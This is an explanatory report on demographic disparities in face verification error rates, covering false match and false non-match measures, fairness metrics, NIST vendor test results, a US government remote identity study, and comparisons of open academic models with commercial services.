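# Bias in open face verification models compared with proprietary systems

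## How face verification works and how its errors are counted

Face verification uses software to determine whether two photographs show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, and banks and welfare offices use it to compare an applicant's selfie with the portrait on an identity card. The comparison is one-to-one, unlike face identification, which searches for one face in a database of many. Identification uses much of the same technology but raises problems of its own.

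Anyone can download some face verification models, while others come only as closed commercial products. Both kinds make mistakes more often for some groups of people than for others, whether people are grouped by race, region of birth, skin tone, sex or age. Such a difference in error rates is called a demographic disparity. Whether open models have larger disparities than proprietary ones can depend on the kind of error one counts and the setting at which one counts it.

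Some of the best-known evidence of bias concerns software that guesses a person's sex from one photograph. Verification compares two photographs and fails in different ways. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a large study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that critics of face recognition kept citing two studies of software that guesses sex.

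### From selfie to decision

To open a bank account from her phone, a woman photographs her identity card and then herself. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lays out a sequence for this kind of check in which the software scans the card, cuts out the portrait, takes the live image from the phone and compares the two faces.

Before the software can compare two faces, a face detector has to find the face in each image, and an alignment step has to rotate and scale it into the standard position that the next component needs. Errors can occur even at this stage. The US Department of Homeland Security tested how well 16 vendors' systems matched smartphone selfies to identity documents, using 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Some systems failed to crop the portrait out of the card, and for a couple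 of vendors those failures differed between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A person whose face the software never extracts gets no score. Testers count such people separately, in the failure-to-acquire rate, so a system that looks accurate on the faces it processed may have failed to process quite a few others.

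The two aligned faces go to the matcher. Its main part is a neural network that turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity, adjusting it until images of one person give similar lists and images of different people give dissimilar ones. The bank's customer need not appear in those photographs. Grother and colleagues explained that the network has no built-in representation of any particular person and usually works on faces absent from its training data.

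The matcher then reduces the two embeddings to one similarity score. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, named cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as the common choices. For embeddings a and b, cosine similarity is

(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Scores from different products do not share a scale. Grother gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from the vendor Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and one from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both scores were strong matches, at a level that pairs of different people reach less than once in two million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair at 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is higher than Paravision's. NIST's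 *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* also warned that a score is not the probability that two images match.

The system declares that two images show the same person if their score is at or above a threshold, and different people if it is below. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, based on how much fraud and inconvenience they will tolerate. Real products often also check image quality and test for masks or replayed video, but these checks are separate from the comparison.

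"Open" can describe three parts of a face verification system: its code, its weights and its training data. Open code defines and trains the network, but by itself it gives the user only an untrained network. Open weights are the numbers that training produced, and with them anyone can compute embeddings, score their own photographs and try out thresholds. Open training data are the labelled photographs, which let outsiders count whose faces went in. One part can be open while the others stay closed. Grother and colleagues credited recent progress in the field partly to open-source neural network software and to face collections gathered from the web, and a company can build on both and still sell a proprietary product. In this report, an open model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, whatever the licence then allows, and a proprietary system is a product whose vendor keeps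 back the weights and training data. Outsiders can still measure a proprietary system's errors, because NIST runs vendors' algorithms as black boxes on photographs that the vendors never see.

### Two errors and the people who bear them

To measure a matcher's errors, a tester collects genuine pairs (two images of one person) and impostor pairs (images of two different people), scores them all, and counts how many scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold T.

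- False match rate, FMR(T) = impostor pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all impostor pairs
- False non-match rate, FNMR(T) = genuine pairs scoring below T ÷ all genuine pairs

These are rates per comparison. Engineers reserve the similar terms "false accept rate" and "false reject rate" for whole transactions, in which a person may get several tries.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. The equal error rate is their value at the threshold where they are equal. Researchers like it because it sums up accuracy in one number without requiring a choice of threshold, but few operators would choose the setting it describes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover identity checks for US government services, require an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 but allow an FNMR a hundred times higher, up to 1 in 100.

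A false non-match rejects the rightful person. Grother and colleagues treated this mostly as an inconvenience that a second attempt will usually fix. That is plausible for a blurred selfie, but less so when the problem is the portrait on the card, which stays the same on every attempt. The harm also depends on what the check controls access to. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, described how states adopted the ID.me verification service during the COVID-19 pandemic without offering a meaningful alternative. People claiming unemployment insurance had to upload documents and a selfie or join an online queue that lasted hours. High rejection rates are not confined to old or amateur software. Three of the vendors in the Homeland Security test had FNMRs above 50%, possibly because of how they had configured their systems.

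A false match lets an impostor pass as someone else. Engineers usually describe this as a security problem for the system's owner, but it also harms the person being impersonated, who is not present at the check and may not know about it. For this reason, NIST requires providers to send a notice to a validated address after each successful identity check, with instructions for recipients to report that they were not the person checked. If a group has a higher false match rate (FMR), strangers can more easily use its members' identity cards.

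The effect of each error rate also depends on how often impostors try. If nobody ever tries to enter an office with a colleague's badge, only the FNMR has any effect.

An FMR also depends on how the impostors are chosen. When people are paired at random, many pairs are easy for any matcher to tell apart, such as a young man and an old woman. A sensible fraudster would pick an identity card with a face like his own. In the Homeland Security test, using impostors who were demographically similar to the card's owner raised the median system's FMR 11-fold, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it at an acceptable level. Grother and colleagues cited an earlier study in which matching impostors by age, sex and race raised the rate by two orders of magnitude. FMRs from random pairs and matched pairs are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

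### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Nearly all systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone. According to NIST, this is because a system usually has no way to adjust its configuration to the person in the photograph. The US identity guidelines require a fixed threshold.

Suppose the impostor scores of two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean is 0 for group A and 0.05 for group B. On average, the matcher then scores two different people from group B as slightly more alike than two different people from group A. A threshold of 0.4 is four standard deviations above group A's mean, and about 1 in 31,600 of that group's impostor pairs score that high. The same threshold is three and a half standard deviations above group B's mean, and about 1 in 4,300 impostor pairs reach it. A shift of only half a standard deviation in the mean makes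 false matches more than seven times as common.

The ratio between the groups' false match rates (FMRs) also changes with the threshold. At 0.3, the same two groups have FMRs of about 1 in 740 and 1 in 160, a ratio of 4.6. At 0.5, the ratio is nearly 12. A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone but increases the relative disparity, so two studies of the same model can report quite different ratios and both be right. Real scores do not follow a normal curve exactly, especially in the far tail where thresholds sit, but the general effect does not depend on the exact shape of the curve.

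If the owner raised the threshold to 0.45 for everybody, group B would get the FMR that group A had at 0.4, but false non-matches would increase. If genuine scores average 0.7 with the same spread, the FNMR would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 160.

Some ways of reporting results hide or understate the disparity. If a researcher picks a separate threshold for each group so that both have the same FMR, only the FNMRs can still differ. Grother and colleagues criticised most academic studies for this, because deployed systems do not set a separate threshold for each group. Calculating an equal error rate for each group has a similar defect. With the genuine scores assumed above, the equal error rate is about 0.023% for group A and 0.058% for group B, a ratio of 2.5. The real system, which uses a single threshold of 0.4, has a ratio above 7.

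The two errors also tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of ongoing test results, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. They rise when poor lighting underexposes dark skin or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people. Disparities in false matches appear even with excellent photographs. They come from shifted score distributions like the one in the example, and the make-up of the training photographs is one possible cause of the shift. A better camera can therefore reduce false non-matches but will do little about a shift built into the model.

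### Putting a number on disparity

The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), allows the disparity between two groups to be expressed as either a difference or a ratio. If one group has an FMR of 1% and another 3%, the disparity is 2 percentage points or a factor of 3. With more groups, such as four with FMRs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 per 100,000, a single measure has to summarize all the rates.

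| Measure | Calculation | Result | Equal treatment gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 8 − 1 | 7 per 100,000 | 0 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 8 ÷ 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 8 ÷ 3.75 | 2.13 | 1 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 8 ÷ 2.83 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 46 ÷ 120 | 0.38 | 0 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 8, or 2.83. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is based on the gaps between groups. The gaps for the six pairs of groups are 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 23. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles the total to 46. It then divides by twice the square of the number of groups times the mean, 2 × 16 × 3.75 = 120, to give a coefficient of about 0.38.

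The worst-to-best ratio is the easiest of these measures to explain, but also the most easily distorted. Suppose the best-treated group's error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per 100,000 and nothing else changes. The ratio rises from 8 to 80, although no group is worse off. Worst over geometric mean rises from 2.83 to 5.03, and the Gini coefficient from 0.38 to 0.46. If the best group has no errors, neither the ratio nor worst over geometric mean can be calculated, because both would require dividing by zero. NIST compared the measures and found none perfect, but treated worst over geometric mean as the leading candidate, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

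Error counts of zero are common in small tests. Grother and colleagues used a rule of thumb that the lowest error rate a test can support is roughly 3 divided by the number of comparisons, and somewhat higher when the same photographs appear in several pairs. A benchmark with 3,000 impostor pairs per group therefore cannot reliably measure FMRs below 1 in 1,000. Each group in the worked example would need 300,000 impostor pairs to measure an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

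The Gini coefficient can handle zeros, but it can mislead in other ways. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, multiplied it by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of groups, to correct a downward bias when there are few groups. This correction raises 0.38 to 0.51. The one-line description on NIST's results page, taken literally, omits a factor of one half and would give 0.77. Without the correction, the highest possible value is 0.75 for four groups and 0.5 for two, so uncorrected coefficients for race and sex cannot be compared directly. Merging groups can also hide inequality. Howard and colleagues showed that error counts of 5, 5 and 10 give a corrected coefficient of 0.25. Pooling the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10, which gives a coefficient of zero.

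Separate figures for false matches and false non-matches are much more informative than a single fairness score. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, combines the two errors by subtracting a weighted sum of the largest FMR gap and the largest FNMR gap from 1. When Howard and colleagues applied it to 126 commercial and open-source algorithms, over 95% of the values were between 0.9 and 1. FNMR gaps are measured in whole percentage points and FMR gaps in small fractions of one, so false matches barely affected the score until they carried more than 99% of the weight.

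Regulators can also limit how much worse any demographic group's error rate may be than the overall rate. NIST sets this limit at 25%. If the four groups contribute equal numbers of pairs, the overall FMR is 3.75 per 100,000 and the limit is 4.69. The group at 8 fails and the group at 4 passes, though the same system might get a different result under another measure.

### How a bad model can look fair

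If all four FMRs were a hundred times higher, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 per 1,000, the ratio would still be 8, the worst FMR divided by the geometric mean would still be 2.83, and the Gini coefficient would still be 0.38. Only the plain difference would change. The relative measures compare groups with one another, so they do not reflect the hundredfold increase in everyone's exposure to impostors.

A bad enough model can score better than a good one when fairness is measured by the ratio between groups' false match rates (FMRs). *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) gives the extreme case of an algorithm that declares every pair a match. The algorithm is useless, but its FMR is 100% for every group, so it scores as perfectly equal. Less extreme models also benefit, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If the best-treated group has an FMR of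 50%, the worst-treated group's FMR can be at most twice as high. If the best-treated group has an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the ratio can reach the thousands.

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked open models that process both images and text to rate how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. On a benchmark with four ethnic groups, the model Ovis1.5 had an equal error rate of 49.18%, where random guessing gives 50%. It could barely tell faces apart, yet it would rank as the fairest of the eight models they analysed because it had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.020. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had an equal error rate of 29.46% and a Gini coefficient of 0.293.

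Wide error margins can also make a weak product look better than it is. Digital Government Hub summarised a study of five commercial selfie-to-document systems, one of which had a false negative rate of 10.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points. The rates for every demographic category fell within that margin, so the system met the study's test of equity even though it rejected about one in ten legitimate applicants.

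Accuracy and equal treatment can go together. On a different benchmark, Öztürk and colleagues found that FaceLLM-8B had both the lowest equal error rate, 5.13%, and the smallest disparity between women and men. Disparity figures need to be read beside the error rates they came from. Howard and colleagues compared 126 algorithms on both accuracy and disparity, using overall FNMR for accuracy and an average of the FMR and FNMR Gini coefficients for disparity. They discarded any algorithm that another beat on both measures, which left nine. One of the nine wrongly rejected 0.22% of genuine pairs and had a disparity score of 0.54; another rejected 0.38% and scored 0.37.

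## Error rates of proprietary systems across groups

Much of what outsiders know about the errors of proprietary face verification systems comes from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers from any country can submit a finished algorithm for free. NIST runs it on photographs from US government files and publishes the error rates. By March 2026 the verification test covered more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

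NIST keeps the test photographs secret, so the results are harder to game than scores on a public benchmark, but nobody outside NIST can repeat the test. In 2019 NIST used mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings, but no selfies like those a bank's app receives.

### One threshold, fifty groups

NIST measures false matches on high-quality frontal portraits of people sorted into 50 groups by region of birth (five regions), age (five groups) and sex. Both people in an impostor pair come from the same group, which makes the test harder than one with random pairs. For each algorithm, NIST applies a single threshold to all groups, set to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000. If an algorithm's false matches were unbiased, its FMR would be the same in all 50 groups.

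For false non-matches, NIST compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with high-quality reference portraits. It sets a stricter threshold for this test, with an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000, and breaks the results down by region of birth. Because the two tests use different thresholds and photographs, an FMR from one table and an FNMR from the other are not the error rates of a single running system.

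The published false match table gives each algorithm's best and worst group, along with summary measures such as the Gini coefficient. It also compares East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35. A buyer whose customers are mostly elderly can therefore look up the comparison for people over 65 instead of relying on a general fairness score.

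Region of birth is a rough substitute for race, so Grother and colleagues (2019) limited their analysis by birthplace to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace might be a reasonable proxy. The results are less informative about people whose families have moved. A Black woman born in Ohio does not belong to any of the regional groups, and the tables do not include skin tone. Only the mugshots in the study came with race labels.

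### What NIST found in 2019

That study was much larger than most academic work on the subject. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Most were commercial, but a few came from universities, and some were prototypes that may not have been for sale.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the application portraits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, though some algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces. On US mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African American and Asian people. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and datasets, but this gap was smaller than the gap between races. Children and elderly people also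 had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

False non-match rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and the pattern depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, the rates were lowest for white and African American people and higher for Asian and American Indian people. In border photographs, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attributed the difference to image quality, because police photograph suspects with equipment standardised to work well across races, while border photographs do not meet such standards.

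They also expected the most accurate algorithms to have smaller disparities, since those algorithms made far fewer errors. Later results only partly support this. In a 2022 report on NIST's follow-up work, Biometric Update said bias had decreased as developers worked on it. For false non-matches, the worst group's rate was between about one and two times the geometric mean of all groups. For false matches, it was between just over 6 and more than 300 times the mean, depending on the algorithm. A NIST presentation from the same period called the differences in false match rates "massive even in cooperative images", meaning photographs of people who willingly face the camera.

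### Where the leading products stand now

Overall accuracy has become very high. In the March 2026 results, an Iris ID algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs with an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million, according to Biometric Update. QazSmartVision, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics were among the most accurate vendors. Grother listed the main remaining causes of error as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, childhood and injury.

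The leading algorithms are now so accurate that they are hard to tell apart on the older tests, and vendors compete more on accuracy across demographic groups and on difficult photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (2026). Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that the leaders changed on several benchmarks in the September 2026 update, but the demographic disparities persisted.

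*A Critical Choice*, by the vendor Paravision, compares the highest FMR that the company's algorithm had in any demographic group with the same figure for the other vendors in NIST's top 25 for overall FNMR. Paravision reported a rate of 0.00086, or about 1 in 1,160, for its own algorithm. The next best vendor's rate was more than five times as large (worse than 1 in 235), and the worst vendor's was more than 24 times as large (worse than 1 in 49). The figures date from June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*.

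Paravision chose a measure on which it ranked first, but the measure is sensible. NIST sets the same overall FMR for every algorithm, so the worst group's rate is comparable between vendors, and a vendor cannot improve it by doing badly on its best group. Because the figure depends on a single group, it is more exposed to chance than an average would be. Even so, a buyer who picked from the top 25 on FNMR alone could have chosen a product that accepted about one in 50 impostors in some group. Paravision's worst rate was almost 29 times the overall FMR at which NIST sets the threshold.

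### One algorithm, country by country

NIST publishes heatmaps to show which people an algorithm confuses with one another, which summary figures do not show. Each heatmap is a grid with the impostor's country of birth on one side and the genuine cardholder's on the other, and each cell gives the FMR for that combination. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of comparisons gives the lowest rate they can support, so a single cell needs about 3 million comparisons to support a rate of one in a million. For an earlier set of heatmaps, NIST made just over 195 billion comparisons between two collections of about 442,000 photographs each, with no person in both.

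In his June 2026 slides, Grother showed the heatmap for innovatrics_011, an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics. It covers men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries, at a single threshold with a nominal FMR of 1 in 33,000. He marked the rates for five pairings of men born in the same country.

| Both men born in | Region | False match rate | False matches per 100,000 impostor pairs | Compared with Poland |
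|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Eastern Europe | 1 in 24,000 | 4 | 1 |
| India | South Asia | 1 in 3,700 | 27 | 6.5 times |
| Mexico | Central America | 1 in 2,600 | 38 | 9 times |
| Vietnam | South-East Asia | 1 in 1,600 | 63 | 15 times |
| Ghana | West Africa | 1 in 1,550 | 65 | 15.5 times |

Two Russian men match falsely about once in 40,000 comparisons, a lower rate than Poland's, so the gap between Ghana and Russia is about 26-fold. That is well below the factor of 100 that Grother and colleagues found between countries in 2019, but one algorithm's results cannot establish a trend. The heatmap also leaves out women, children and elderly people, who all had higher false match rates in 2019.

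The algorithm rarely confuses people from distant regions. For example, it falsely matches a man born in Ghana with a man born in Poland at most about once in a million comparisons. But it falsely matches men from Ghana and Haiti about once in 4,600 comparisons, five times as often as it matches two Polish men, even though the heatmap places Ghana and Haiti in different regions. Many Haitians have West African ancestors, so the errors probably depend more on appearance than on birthplace.

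A single nominal error rate hides these differences from a system's owner. If the owner sets the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 33,000, the rate for young Polish men is close to that figure, but the rate for young Ghanaian men is about 21 times as high. The US identity guidelines cap the FMR at 1 in 10,000. The Polish rate is well below that limit, while the Ghanaian rate is more than six times the limit. Consumer products also advertise single figures. Apple gives an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, though it warns that the rate is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, as Grother noted.

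The owner of a highly accurate algorithm can reduce the harm by setting a stricter threshold, even if the ratio between groups stays large. Suppose the owner moved the nominal FMR from 1 in 33,000 to one in a million. If the rate for Ghanaian men stayed at 21 times the nominal figure, it would fall to about 1 in 47,000. A stricter threshold tends to widen the relative gap, but even if the multiple doubled, the rate would be about 1 in 23,000. The stricter threshold would also cause more false rejections, but strong algorithms produce few of them. Iris ID's entry rejected only about 1% of genuine pairs at a nominal FMR of one in a million. The owner of a weaker matcher would have to reject many more genuine users to give the same protection.

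### Complete identity checks on people's own phones

NIST tests matchers on existing photographs, but a complete identity check can also reject people because of a badly photographed card or a failed liveness test, which checks that the selfie shows a live person. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the US government, wanted to know whether such checks would keep some groups from reaching public services. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reported results for five commercial products and 3,991 people. One of the products rejected about one in ten legitimate applicants yet passed the study's test of equity.

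The agency recruited participants across the United States and its territories between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants stated their race or ethnicity, sex and age and chose their skin tone from the ten-shade Monk scale. They then used their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of the five products, in random order. They did not learn whether a product had accepted them. The vendors appear under animal names to keep them anonymous. Three of the five used matching algorithms that NIST had tested.

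Fatima and colleagues counted every rejection of a genuine person as an error, whichever component caused it. To separate real disparities from chance, they drew 1,000 random samples from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In each sample, they recalculated every group's error rate and recorded the largest shift from a group's original rate. They used these shifts to set a margin around each vendor's average, and called a vendor inequitable for a demographic category if any group in that category fell outside the margin.

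| Vendor | Average false rejection rate | Range within the margin | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants (higher); participants with the four darkest skin tones (higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

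Dingo showed the clearest harm, rejecting more than 21.3% of genuine attempts by Black participants and by people with the four darkest skin tones. Wombat also had a disparity, but it favored Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, whom it rejected unusually rarely. Hedgehog rejected more than half of all genuine users, but no group's rejection rate fell outside the system's range.

The ranges are so wide that Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another, a threefold difference, without failing. They are wide partly because some groups were small. Only 576 participants chose one of the four darkest skin tones, and their rejection rates were close to the upper limit for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger. Including Dingo, people with dark skin did conspicuously badly on four of the five products. These four findings are not independent, because the same 576 people tried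 all the products. But they are all in the same direction, and a larger sample might have turned some of the results near the limit into clear disparities.

The rejection rates are far higher than those in NIST's tests. Marmot, the best product, wrongly rejected 10.5% of attempts, while a matcher outside NIST's top hundred rejected about 1% of genuine pairs of border photographs. Poor lighting, an unreadable card or a failed liveness test could account for much of the difference. Fatima and colleagues left the analysis of individual causes for later work, so it is unclear from their results whether Dingo's matcher, its camera software or some other component disadvantaged Black participants. The cause makes no difference to someone locked out of a benefits account, but a developer needs to know it to judge whether a better matcher would help.

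The true rates may be higher because the analysis included only people who finished the checks for all five vendors, and those who gave up may have been less comfortable with the technology. The study also did not report false matches. The researchers submitted some known fraudulent transactions to make sure that vendors had not tuned their products to accept everyone, but they left these out of the results. The study therefore covers only false rejections, where NIST usually finds smaller disparities than in false matches. Dingo could look better or worse on false matches.

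### Larger disparities in database search

Proprietary algorithms can have even larger disparities when they search a database for a face, as police forces do. This is identification, not verification, and its error rates are not comparable with the ones above. Each comparison in a search is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

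1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

At the Innovatrics rates, a search for a young Polish man among 1,000 other young Polish men would produce a false match about 4% of the time, compared with about 48% for a Ghanaian man among 1,000 Ghanaian men. A sensible operator would use a much stricter threshold for searches, and NIST cautioned that some search algorithms do not work as a series of independent comparisons. But it warned that search magnifies demographic effects when both the database and the people searched for include the affected group.

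In another heatmap, Grother gave measured results for search algorithms at a threshold meant to produce a false match in 1 of every 500 searches. In one case he highlighted, searches for East Asian women returned a different East Asian woman 1 time in 16. The corresponding rate for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300, roughly 80 times lower. An operator who knew only the overall setting would greatly underestimate how often searches for East Asian women produce false matches.

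Searches can also miss men more often than women. Grother reported that one commercial algorithm, searching for people ten years after their first photograph, missed 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers and 15.5% of women who had. At most other ages, men were easier to recognise. Some competing algorithms did much better on the same task.

In 2019, Grother and colleagues found that some developers' search algorithms were highly accurate and had no detectable demographic difference in false positives. They noted that a search algorithm can reduce such differences by using the other faces in the database, which are not available to a purely one-to-one system.

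## Open and commercial matchers tested on the same faces

NIST tests mostly commercial algorithms, so its tables show little about how far open models trail proprietary systems. Measuring that gap requires running both kinds of matcher on the same photographs. Researchers have done this several times since 2019, usually with photographs of celebrities, and their results agree more on accuracy than on disparity.

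### A near tie in 2019

*Racial Faces in the Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2019) compared four commercial services with four academic models. The test set of the same name contains web photographs of about 11,400 celebrities, grouped under the labels Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. Each group has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which show the same person. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of pairs that a system classified correctly.

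| System | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | African errors ÷ Caucasian errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 87.60 | 82.83 | 79.67 | 75.83 | 1.95 |
| Face++ | 93.90 | 88.55 | 92.47 | 87.50 | 2.05 |
| Baidu | 89.13 | 86.53 | 90.27 | 77.97 | 2.03 |
| Amazon | 90.45 | 87.20 | 84.87 | 86.27 | 1.44 |
| **Mean of services** | 90.27 | 86.28 | 86.82 | 81.89 | 1.86 |
| Center-loss | 87.18 | 81.92 | 79.32 | 78.00 | 1.72 |
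| SphereFace | 90.80 | 87.02 | 82.95 | 82.28 | 1.93 |
| ArcFace | 92.15 | 88.00 | 83.98 | 84.93 | 1.92 |
| VGGFace2 | 89.90 | 86.13 | 84.93 | 83.38 | 1.65 |
| **Mean of academic models** | 90.01 | 85.77 | 82.80 | 82.15 | 1.79 |

The commercial services misclassified 9.73% of Caucasian pairs and 18.11% of African pairs on average, a ratio of 1.86. The academic models misclassified 9.99% and 17.85%, a ratio of 1.79. On these two groups, the academic models were about as accurate as the services and had a slightly smaller disparity.

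The individual systems differed more than the averages did. Face++ was the most accurate system on all four groups, but it had the largest ratio between African and Caucasian errors, while Amazon had the smallest. The academic models averaged 17.20% errors on Asian faces, against 13.18% for the commercial services, but that gap was entirely due to the two Chinese companies, Face++ and Baidu. Microsoft and Amazon averaged 17.73%, slightly more than the academic models. NIST similarly found that year that some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates (FMRs) on East Asian faces.

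The near tie is largely due to the choice of pairs. Most systems would have scored close to 100% on random pairs, so Wang and colleagues used cosine similarity to pick difficult ones, in which one person looks different in two photographs or two people look alike. Even Face++ got 6% of Caucasian pairs wrong, which is more errors than any bank would accept. Banks run matchers at strict thresholds on mostly easy pairs, and a vendor's advantage under those conditions would not show up in this sample. Accuracy also combines false matches and false non-matches, so the ratio of 1.86 can't be compared with the much larger ratios between FMRs that NIST reports.

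The ArcFace model in the test was also small, a 34-layer network trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has half a million photographs of 10,000 celebrities. It still beat three of the four services on Caucasian and Indian faces. A larger open model might well have outperformed the services.

Later open models have done far better on the same pairs. *DenseFace* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 98.88% for a 100-layer network trained on WebFace12M, a collection of about 12 million web photographs. Its average error rate is therefore about 1.1%, compared with 12.7% for the small ArcFace model of 2019. The relative disparity between groups did not shrink. The new network's error rate was 2.5 times as high on its worst group (1.45%) as on its best (0.57%), compared with twice as high for the old model.

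### Services with too few errors to compare

Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, tested six academic models and three commercial services on 905 verification questions. They also tested 545 people on samples of these questions. Each question showed two celebrity photographs, and in impostor pairs both people had the same sex and skin type.

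| Accuracy on | People | Academic models | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 73.4% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 80.1% | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 78.7% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 83.1% | 94.9% | 98.9% |

The academic models got 8.0% of pairs wrong for darker-skinned women and 5.1% to 5.3% for the other groups. Their disparities by sex and skin type were statistically significant and about as large as those of the human participants.

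Amazon's service and Face++ each scored above 97.3%, which means each gave at most 24 wrong answers to 905 questions spread over 12 combinations of sex and skin type. Dooley and colleagues concluded that these services made too few errors to measure a disparity. A large relative disparity could still exist, but finding it would take a much bigger test. The third service, Microsoft's Azure, scored 93.3%, and the researchers found that its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times as high for men as for women.

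The table's figures for commercial services probably cover only Amazon and Face++, because they look too high to include Azure. The four figures average about 98.6%, but the average of all three services would be only 97.8% even if Amazon and Face++ had made no errors.

Dooley and colleagues trained the academic models for the study on photographs of 9,277 people from CelebA, a public set of celebrity pictures, so these were also not the models a developer would download. The gap in accuracy shows how far two leading companies were ahead of a university team with a modest training set in 2021. It is weaker evidence about open models trained on millions of photographs.

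### Why clean comparisons are rare

A vendor can change a cloud service without telling anyone, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, measured the accuracy of Amazon's service in 2022 and again in 2024, and found that it had improved. To check whether easier photographs were responsible, they ran the 2024 service on the 2022 photographs. The improvement remained, so they concluded that Amazon had probably changed its model. The Amazon figures from 2019 and 2021 may therefore describe models that customers can no longer use.

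NIST can test a model on its secret photographs only if somebody submits the model. Knott and colleagues pointed out that some vendors never submit their software and that NIST does not test cloud services. Independent experts also cannot check the secret photographs for differences between groups, such as worse lighting for one group.

Developers may have trained their models on the same public photographs used to test them. Wang and colleagues took the images for Racial Faces in the Wild from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs that many developers of open models have used for training. They removed people who also appeared in two other training sets, CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2, but a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M may still have been trained on the faces in the test. Such overlap makes a model look more accurate than it would be on strangers. Outsiders can check for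 it when the training set is public, but they can only guess when the system is proprietary.

Knott and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using only photographs that had appeared online in the previous 12 months. Vendors were unlikely to have trained on those images, though they could have trained on older pictures of the same people. The researchers tested five cloud services and no open models. Amazon and Verigram, two of the most accurate, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women in the celebrity photographs. The pattern was different in a second set of photographs, which showed Olympic athletes, so Knott and colleagues cautioned that the choice of photographs might explain much of the apparent bias.

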